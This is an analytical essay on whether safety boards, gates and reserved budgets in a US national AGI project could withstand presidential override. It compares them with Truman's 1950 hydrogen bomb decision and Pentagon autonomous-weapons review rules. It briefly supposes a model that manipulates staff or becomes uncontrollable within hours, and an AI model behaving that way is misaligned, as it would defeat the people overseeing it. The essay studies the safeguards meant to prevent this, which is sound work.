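# Whether Internal Safety Vetoes in a National AGI Project Survive Emergency and Executive Override

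## What an internal safety veto is and how one can be overridden

A national AGI project would be a government-directed program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies build the most capable AI systems today, but some people in and around Washington have proposed that the United States government take over the work, as it did with the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Their proposals often include an internal safety veto, which would give someone inside the project the power to stop or refuse a step on safety grounds. Both law and history bear on whether that veto would hold against a president who wants to go ahead because of a war, an emergency or a rival's progress.

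A prominent call for such a project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on relations with China. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that the commission's 2024 report urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. In a program whose stated purpose includes racing, many of the people running it would see a refusal to take the next step as a refusal to do the job.

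By early December 2026 the government had announced no national AGI project. It had a task force and an agreement with the companies. On September 29 President Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's text says it may later make sense to turn its steps into law.

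Under the accord, each company agrees to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to have an internal team and an auditor by the end of December and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. They also aim for a first compliance review by the board committees by the end of January. No statute backs these commitments to monitor, report and fix problems, and they give no one in government the power to stop a training run.

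The task force is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One subject is whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress. This matters for vetoes because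 a president who creates a body on his own authority can generally dissolve it the same way.

In November the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's existing programs continued unchanged, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. The new name can mislead, because the office supports military software and data systems and is not an AGI project.

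### Board, gate and reserved budget

The internal safeguards in these proposals take three forms, often combined. A board is a group of people whose approval the project needs before it may act. A gate is a point in development that the project may not pass until it meets a stated safety condition, such as producing a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A reserved budget is money or computing time that the project must spend on safety work and nothing else.

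A reserved budget acts as a veto when the project's next step needs what is in the reserve, though it looks less like a veto than a board or a gate does. Suppose safety researchers hold a fifth of the project's chips and the next training run needs every chip the project has. The run cannot start until the researchers give up their share. A gate needs somebody to judge whether the project has met the condition, so in practice it usually depends on a board or an official.

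### A board with the last word

Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a fairly detailed design for an internal safety veto. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but wants to limit the damage if it does. She thinks the government might attempt this through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts.

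The design centers on a civilian-led board of technical experts. Congress would give it statutory power to approve or forbid training a large model at a new threshold of computing power and using a model inside the project for specified kinds of research. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the appointment process on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. She needs a different model for the board's powers, because the department must respond to the Safety Board's recommendations but need not accept them. The closest precedent she finds is the five-member commission that heads the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and makes binding policy on reactor safety. But that commission mostly regulates power plant operators,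 and regulating a program that the president himself is pushing would be different.

The board would examine each model at four checkpoints:

1. before pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data;
2. after pre-training and before post-training, in which engineers adapt the model to particular uses and add safety features;
3. before the project puts the model to use internally, for example to speed up its own research;
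4. whenever someone wants to give the model access to further systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical team must present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board must vote to let the project continue. A simple majority is enough for minor, reversible decisions, such as approving a new evaluation method. If the team cannot make its case, the project cannot move past the checkpoint, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

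A board that honestly applied that last rule might refuse quite often. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that full safety cases were not yet possible for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025, and she concludes that pauses are likely. A president would then run into the veto during routine work, which would strain his patience with the board well before any emergency.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run immediately. The employee would need to go through only one person, a designated point of contact, who would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need more senior agreement. She suggests a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within the hour, then escalation within several more hours to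 the board and a senior official of the executive branch. If nobody settles the matter lower down, the board decides, and a decision to resume requires a supermajority. She recognizes that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt a run, and offers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause. That version would fail if a model could become uncontrollable within minutes or hours, which she thinks nobody has ruled out.

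In this design, the president could also order an immediate halt on his own authority, for instance in a diplomatic crisis over the project's progress. For security, the data centers would not be connected to outside networks, so he would have no remote switch and would send his order through the designated employee.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board the final say on resuming, but she does not consider a president who orders the project to resume anyway. If Congress gave the board that final say, such an order would, on its face, break the statute. An employee in an isolated data center would still receive it and have to choose between the president's instruction and the board's refusal. After a pause, Hastings-Woodhouse would have the United States tell China that it has stopped, offer evidence of the danger and start work toward a treaty, all of which would require a president who had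 accepted the pause. She also does not propose a reserved budget, which might have left the safety teams with some resources if the president overrode the board.

### Six routes around a refusal

An override is any act by which the executive gets past a veto. There are six main routes:

- Order: the president tells the staff to go ahead despite the refusal, and they obey.
- Waiver: an official invokes an exception that the rule itself contains.
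- Dismissal: the president removes members who refused, where he can, and finds others who will agree.
- Defunding: the executive withholds or moves the money, staff or computing time on which the veto depends.
- Reinterpretation: lawyers or managers decide that the rule does not reach the case in hand.
- Concealment: the project takes the step without telling the people who could refuse it.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design protects against some of these better than others. Concealing a very large training run would be hard, because it uses many chips and people, and her board has the same access to data centers, information and personnel as on-site contractors. She also recognizes that a waiver can weaken a safety rule, and cites the policy that the AI company Anthropic had when she wrote, which let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it.

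The veto is more vulnerable to reinterpretation. The board must approve training at a new threshold of computing power, so a manager in a hurry might describe the next run as a continuation of the last one. The board's remit is also open to dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse confines it, as far as possible, to technical safety and leaves strategy to the wider policy establishment, but concedes that no clear line separates the two. A White House lawyer could argue that the real question is how much risk the country should accept to stay ahead of China, and that the board has no say in it because it is a question of strategy.

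The supermajority rule gives less protection than it may seem to. On a board of five, any threshold above three fifths means four members must approve a run, so two can block it. This makes a refusal easier to reach but does nothing to protect it afterward. If exactly two members have voted no, the president needs only to change one member's vote or replace that member.

### The override argument

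The sceptic about internal vetoes can put the case as an argument with four premises.

1. Authority: the president has the legal power to displace the veto, or a claim to that power on which his subordinates will act.
2. Means: the executive controls the people, chips and money that the step requires.
3. No timely remedy: neither Congress nor the courts nor anyone else can stop him before the step is taken.
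4. Motive: in a war, an emergency or a close race, he will want to take it.

Therefore no internal safety veto can hold.

The second half of the first premise is important because an unlawful order can still work if it looks lawful enough, for long enough, to the people who carry it out. Concealment doesn't require even the appearance of lawfulness. The third premise is unusually strong in this setting because a court that strikes down an order six months later cannot easily undo its effects. By then the training run has produced a model, which the project may have used or a foreign state may have stolen. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a model might do serious harm before its training is complete.

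The reasons for starting a national project are also reasons not to stop it. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that if the government centralizes development to beat China to AGI, slowing down at the crucial time may become politically harder, even with a bigger lead. A false belief that a rival is close can have the same effect. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later came to think that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the haste. She proposes strictly separating the people who track foreign AI programs from the people who build the American one, so that nobody can exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

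Suppose all four premises are true. The first three show that a president can override the veto, and the fourth that he would want to, but he might still decide against it. An override might require him to dismiss respected experts in public or lose scientists whom the project needs, and he might prefer to accept three more weeks of safety testing. Friction is the delay, exposure and political damage that an override causes even when it succeeds. A hard stop is a stronger barrier, a veto that the executive cannot get past in the time that matters. If the argument is sound, it rules out hard stops, but it leaves open how much friction a veto can create and how often that friction would change a president's mind.

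Writers on centralization disagree about how far to trust existing checks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government AGI project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) and on the whole welcomed it. He trusts the US government's constitutional checks, which have lasted for more than two centuries, more than the boards of private companies. Hastings-Woodhouse is neutral on centralization but sees one advantage in a single project, which could set one group of thresholds for pausing without the worry that the least careful company would pull ahead.

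Forethought tentatively takes the opposite view, that centralization is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. Competing projects have the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's malpractice, but a single project would have no competitors to do this. Its internal checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. This seems right for checks that the executive imposes on itself, but less obviously right for a veto that Congress has written into law, which no president can repeal alone. The checks that Aschenbrenner trusts are mostly outside the project and tend to be slow. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the third premise, and on how quickly an outside check can work once a president has decided to act.

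### Fourteen days

A hypothetical case makes different kinds of veto easier to compare. The five-member board of a national AGI project has examined the safety case for the next training run, the largest so far, and has refused to approve it. Intelligence officials tell the president that a rival is close behind. He wants the run to start within 14 days, and the board will not change its mind.

A president can easily sign an order or obtain a favorable legal opinion within two weeks, but Congress would have very little time to pass a bill. A court can issue a temporary order within days, but only if someone with the right to sue knows what is happening, and in a classified project perhaps nobody does. Defunding the board would be too slow to help the president, since the board still would not have given its approval. If the obstacle is a reserved budget of chips, however, he only needs to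 take the chips.

If the board's refusal is still keeping the chips idle on the fifteenth day, the veto has worked as a hard stop, at least for the period the president cared about. If the run has begun, the remaining questions are how late it started, who found out and what consequences the president faced. The answers depend on what backs the board's refusal, which the case leaves open. It might be an act of Congress, a directive that an earlier president signed, or a set of keys that the machines need to run. It might also be only expert advice, in which case the president can start the run without having to get around any rule.

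## Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb against his advisers' recommendation

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in the winter of 1949–50 could only advise against it. They advised the body that ran the American nuclear weapons program, and most of its members agreed with them, but President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949 (Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). Most American atomic scientists had guessed in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, according to the physicist Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), and the Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. The timing still surprised officials in Washington, who had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and the news came on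 top of the Berlin blockade and the Communist victories in China.

Most of the proposed responses would have enlarged the existing program. The exception was a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then usually called the Super. An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while the Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Its designers expected it to be roughly a thousand times as powerful. The physicist Edward Teller had promoted the idea for years. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, now took it up, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

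### What the advisers recommended

The commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to advise it on scientific and technical matters. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met on October 29 and 30. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

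In its report of October 30, the General Advisory Committee (1949) called for more fissile material, more weapons for battlefield use, and work on the "booster", a device in which a little fusion makes a fission bomb more efficient. It gave a determined effort to build the Super "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, but warned that nobody could be confident in a design without building and exploding one. All eight nevertheless opposed an all-out effort at that time.

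The advisers differed on how firmly the country should renounce the weapon. James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer and four others also signed. The six wanted an unqualified commitment. They argued that the bomb's power had no inherent limit, that using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale, and that this danger outweighed any military advantage. They also argued that building a Super would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer an attack. They hoped American restraint would set an example.

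Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi used stronger language in their minority annex, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to renounce the Super on ethical grounds and invite other nations to pledge the same. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. But much of their position depended on the Soviet reply, while the majority would have opposed the weapon whatever Moscow did.

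The commissioners split three to two. In their November memorandum to Truman, which Lilienthal forwarded as chairman (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), he and Commissioners Pike and Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to use the threat of it to reopen arms control talks with Moscow through secret channels. If the talks failed or looked hopeless, and the military agreed, the two would favor developing the weapon and announcing the decision publicly.

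All five commissioners told Truman that the decision was his. Ordinarily, they explained, the commission consulted the Defense Department and then took full responsibility for deciding whether to develop a new type of weapon. This time it referred the question to him because the stakes were so large and McMahon's committee was about to act. The three opponents therefore never used their modest power to decline to start until the president instructed them. Under the supermajority rule that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an AGI board, the two members who were willing to go ahead, with conditions, would have been too few to approve the work.

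### The order of January 31, 1950

Other advisers disagreed with the scientists. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on November 23 that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. They argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it, and that the military case decisively outweighed the moral objections. Two days later Strauss (1949), in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, dropped the idea of trying talks first and urged development at the highest priority, subject only to the views of the Defense Department on the weapon's military value and of the State Department on the diplomacy.

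Truman referred the matter to a special committee of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal. The opponents, who had been a majority on the commission, now had one seat out of three. Acheson's aide R. Gordon Arneson recalled, in Niel Johnson's *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990), that Acheson talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal but was not persuaded. Arneson thought that he, Acheson and the two other State Department officials most involved had believed from the start that there was no real choice.

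The three men took their report to Truman on January 31, 1950. The usual account is that the meeting lasted only minutes and that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said the United States therefore had no choice. That exchange does not appear in his letter or public statement of that day, so it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed. Either way, he already had a written answer in the commission's November memorandum, which Lilienthal and the other two opponents had approved. The memorandum listed among its agreed premises that the Soviets could probably develop the weapon in about the time the Americans would need.

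Truman's letter to Lilienthal that day, archived as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), directed the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible and to decide the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said he had told the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The statement gave little indication that anyone had proposed stopping the work during the previous three months.

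Truman cited his responsibility as commander in chief but declared no emergency and invoked no special statute. Congress had given the General Advisory Committee the job of advising the commission, which it did, and the commission then advised the president. He needed none of the six routes around a veto, because nobody had refused him anything. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a president would deal with a board whose consent the law required. It does show that a purely advisory body can be expert, united against the next step and right about much of the science, and still pose no legal obstacle to the president.

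The January order was narrower than the all-out effort that Teller and his allies wanted, and it appeared to leave the larger decision open. But the advisers had already explained that a feasibility study would be hard to separate from development, because the only convincing test of a Super was to build and explode one. Truman ordered a wider policy review on the same day as the January order, and the paper recommending that review, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether a feasibility program "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". A gate in an AGI project could have the same defect if the only way to learn whether a model is dangerous is to train it.

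The limit did not last long. In February the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, according to a note in the State Department's published papers. Fuchs, a physicist, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. He had attended an earlier American conference on the Super, according to the Nuclear Museum, so Washington had to assume that Moscow knew what had been discussed there. The special committee reported again in March. Early that month, according to The New York Review of Books, a further secret order called for an all-out effort, which the scientists had opposed in October.

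### A debate that few people could join

York describes the argument over the Super as brief, intense and highly secret, and it took place almost entirely inside the government. The General Advisory Committee, which opposed building the weapon, asked the government to declassify enough about it to allow a public statement of policy. The commissioners thought public discussion was both inescapable and desirable, and Smyth wrote that a decision either way "cannot and should not be secret". But the Joint Chiefs held that even a finding about whether the weapon was feasible was a military secret of the highest classification.

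Truman announced the decision but kept control of the facts behind it. In his letter to Lilienthal, he asked that no further official information about the project be released without his approval. When a reporter later asked whether he agreed with McMahon that the hydrogen bomb called for a nationwide debate, Truman asked whether the reporter had read Acheson's statement of the day before. McMahon favored the bomb, so calls for public discussion came not only from its opponents.

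Secrecy hurt the Super's opponents more than its supporters. The supporters only had to persuade Truman. The opponents had no formal power, and their best hope of making a refusal last was to find allies in Congress, the press or the wider scientific community, most of whom did not have the facts. In 1952, The Nation's *Thoughts on the H-Bomb* questioned how effective civilian control could be when so few civilians had the information they needed to make basic policy. The government did not declassify most of the October report until 1974, too late for its arguments to affect the decision.

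Secrecy only partly explains why Truman overrode his advisers. The people who decided had read the scientists' arguments, and Acheson had questioned several of the scientists in person. A public debate in early 1950, months after the Soviet test and during a spy scandal, might well have strengthened the demand for the bomb.

### Was the advice right?

The advisers judged the technical prospects rather well. In 1949 their committee gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years. The design under consideration at the time did not work, and in August 1950 Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. The breakthrough came in the spring of 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found an arrangement in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion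 explosion of any size. The United States tested it on November 1, 1952, three years after the committee's estimate, in a device code-named Mike that yielded ten megatons.

The majority's forecast about the Soviets was less accurate. It had thought it "by no means certain" that they would produce a Super within a decade, but they tested one, of a few megatons, in November 1955. York replies that American success may have helped them. Soviet physicists learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, and the fallout may have given them clues to that design.

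York also asks whether it would have been safe to follow the advice. He is a useful witness because he had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and did not oppose nuclear arms. He assumes that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have kept developing boosters and larger fission bombs, as the committee recommended. In his scenario, the Soviets test a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, as they did in reality. It yields a few hundred kilotons, but the United States already has a 500-kiloton fission bomb, so the balance hardly changes. The United States detects the test, starts a crash program and explodes its own Super between September 1955 and April 1956.

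In York's "worst plausible" version, the Soviets still get their Super in November 1955, within months of the Americans. In the version he finds most probable, they lack the stimulus of the American Mike test and get it only in 1957 or 1958, well after the Americans. Since a country typically needs several years to turn a prototype into a large stock of weapons, he thinks a gap of a few months would have mattered less than production capacity, where the United States was ahead. He also sees a chance, though much less than even, of a far better outcome, in which the weapon arrived late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to negotiate limits on it.

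York makes a strong argument against the belief that following the advice would have led to disaster. Its weakest point is the assumption that American scientists would still have found the Teller-Ulam design on schedule. They came up with the idea during calculations for a 1951 test, code-named George, that the government had added in response to the Soviet bomb. Without a Super program, that test might not have happened. York answers that the booster work would have supplied some of the same data and that far better computers were available by 1953, which is plausible but hard to prove.

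In January 1950 Truman could not have known that the Soviets were almost six years from a true Super, and York himself says that both countries began high-priority programs at about the same time. A president who expected a rival to go ahead regardless, and whose own commission had told him that a Soviet weapon might take no longer than an American one, had reason to worry about delay. The advisers' best answer was that a large stock of atomic bombs would deter an attack even if the Soviets got the Super first, and York's reconstruction mostly supports them.

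Nobody tested whether Moscow would have agreed to stop. Four of the thirteen advisers and commissioners who gave an opinion wanted to approach the Soviets about the Super itself. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a public pledge, and Dean and Strauss had suggested secret talks. According to The New York Review of Books, neither government raised the question with the other. Arneson, who had spent years in atomic negotiations with the Soviets, thought there was no hope of an enforceable agreement under Stalin. He may have been right, but following the advice to ask first would have done little harm.

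### What the advisers changed, and what it cost

The government accepted much of the committee's advice apart from its recommendation on the Super. It substantially expanded the production of fissile material and continued work on the booster, although it had already scheduled a booster test before the Soviet explosion. The large fission bomb, which the physicist Hans Bethe had proposed as a substitute for the Super, became a backup. These parts of the advice gave the president more weapons or more options, so he had no reason to resist them.

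It is harder to find any effect of the report on the decision that mattered. Truman gave his order three months after the report, and some of that time went to hearing the objections. But the program then waited more than a year for a workable idea, so the delay probably didn't change when the weapon was ready. The policy review that accompanied the order produced *NSC 68*, which portrayed the Soviet Union as an expansionist power, and did not give the opponents the second hearing it might have. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* shows that by the late summer of 1950 the chairman of the commission was Dean, one of the two members who had been prepared to go ahead.

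In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, which shut him out of all government work. The case against him included both his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past Communist associations. Critics had come to suspect that he and the committee had exaggerated the technical difficulties to block a weapon they disliked on moral grounds. York thinks the committee's report refutes this, because it gave a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, which was about as favorable a forecast as anyone could honestly have given in 1949.

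In any secret project, the executive can silence an adviser by revoking his clearance, because the adviser can then no longer see the work he is supposed to judge. The executive does not have to win the argument or formally dismiss him from a board. Other advisers can see this happen and may become more careful about what they write down. In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission gave Oppenheimer its Fermi Award. Its chairman by then was Seaborg, who had missed the October 1949 meeting.

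## Safety gates that rest on executive policy

A president could, without asking Congress, create a safety board with veto power by executive order, or a cabinet secretary could write one into a department's rules. Until someone changed the text, a veto would bind the project's staff, unlike the hydrogen bomb advisers' opinion. But whoever can make such a rule can usually waive, rewrite or revoke it. Formal regulations are somewhat harder to undo because an agency must generally give public notice and take comments before repealing one. That requirement does not cover orders, directives or memoranda, and it exempts military functions.

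A president can revoke executive policy with very little text. One sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". Like most such documents, NSPM-11 also says that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If the project ignored a safety official's refusal, the official would therefore have trouble suing under a similar directive.

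### The review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already has a gate of this kind for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets on their own. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires three officials to approve a covered weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

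At the first stage, the reviewers check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the developers have a plan for realistic testing. At the second, they check that testing has confirmed that the design works. If they do not approve, the directive's flow chart ends in an instruction not to develop or field the system.

As written, this is a fairly strong gate. All three reviewers must agree, so any one of them can block a weapon. An approved weapon must go back through both stages if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, which makes it harder for a manager to pass off a new system as a small update. But the directive exempts several kinds of weapon, including some defensive ones that a human operator supervises. It does not cover cyber capabilities or any AI system that is not a weapon, so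 it would not apply to training a general-purpose model.

A one-sentence provision lets any of the four officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase or require written reasons, an expiry date or a report. A weapon needs three approvals to pass the review, but a single official can request a waiver, even after two colleagues have refused approval. The directive's separate testing rules would still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes".

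It is hard to tell whether the gate has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean that no program had met the criteria, or that any that did had received a waiver. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons they had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

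Congress has since added reporting duties, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists. The secretary must tell the defense committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. These laws do not require Congress's consent for a change or a waiver.

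NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never before had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce human judgment over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed what it should contain. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. Regular revision makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives the executive a yearly opportunity to weaken the safety gate.

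### A board for removing barriers

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, as the administration now also calls the Pentagon. He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). In AI safety, alignment means that a system reliably pursues the goals its makers intend, but the memorandum does not define the word, and Hegseth may have meant it more loosely. Either way, an official who wants to hold a system back for safety reasons has to argue against stated policy.

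The memorandum ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could not forbid legal uses. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, which led to a long dispute. In May, eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). When suppliers give up their own limits, only the law and the department's policies restrict how it uses their AI, and the department can change its policies.

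Hegseth also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate. On its face, the board's authority could extend to Directive 3000.09, including the testing rules that the deputy secretary's waiver leaves in place. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

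*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, argues that the memorandum turns governance from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". That describes the board's power fairly, but is perhaps too harsh on the whole list of blockers, which also includes slow hiring and contracting that many people who care about safety would like to speed up. But the memorandum wrongly treats a form that wastes a month and a test that might find a dangerous fault as the same kind of problem.

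Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary waive a review without giving reasons. In September, Hegseth went further in a memorandum on counter-drone systems. Anyone who rejects a request to use such a system must sign an explanation, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must alert the secretary's front office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

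The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive what Congress has enacted. Hegseth made the same distinction in October, when he told officials to identify regulations that hinder the adoption of technology and could be revised by the department without congressional action, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. If a safety gate in a national AGI project existed only in a directive, it could be waived or revised without Congress.

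### An order that lasted less than fifteen months

A new president can end a policy more completely than any waiver. Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Among other things, it required companies training the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. He did not need a vote, a hearing or evidence that the order had failed. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it.

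Biden's order gave nobody the power to stop a training run, so its revocation shows nothing about how staff would respond to a refusal. But an AGI safety board that existed only by executive order would have no better legal protection. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting a regular requirement, but had not finished it when Biden left office. Repealing a finished regulation would probably have taken the new administration months.

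Trump revoked the order in public, but a president could put the rules for an AGI project into a classified document like the annex that NSPM-11 provides for. He could then weaken the gate without most of Congress or the public knowing that it had changed or even existed.

### Surviving on paper

Congress can keep officials from abolishing an office by memorandum and still leave it short of staff. It created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. By law, a major weapons program may not move from low-rate to full-rate production until the director has reported on its tests to the secretary of defense and Congress. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that requirement. The report does not have to be favorable, so the department can still buy a weapon that performed badly once the secretary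 and Congress have received the report.

In May 2025 Hegseth issued a memorandum cutting the director's office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous strength. He said a review had found redundant and non-statutory functions there. The cut is hard to challenge because the law requires the director to have sufficient staff but sets no number. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's budget by two thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

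The law that creates the gate is still in force, but much less staff, money and information are available to apply it. How this affects a veto depends on what happens when nobody reaches a decision. If a project needs a positive finding of safety before it can proceed, an understaffed board delays it, which favors caution until the president loses patience. If the project can proceed unless somebody finds a fault, the same shortage favors haste. Full-rate production has to wait for the test director's report, but a director with half the staff can keep up by sending less detailed reports.

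Understaffing can weaken a policy in the same way. A 2021 Pentagon memorandum set out six tenets for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had permission in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had hired three and was unlikely to fill the remaining posts.

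The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. These gaps arose while the tenets were still in force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

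In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the 3000.09 review into law, which would put it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. Liang reports that the same text would make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected, in the same year that the Pentagon asked for deep cuts to that office's budget. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Negotiators had not finished a final bill when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

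### What makes a waiver narrow

The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets one official, the chief AI officer, waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the technical and operational reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He noted that the waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress and never expires.

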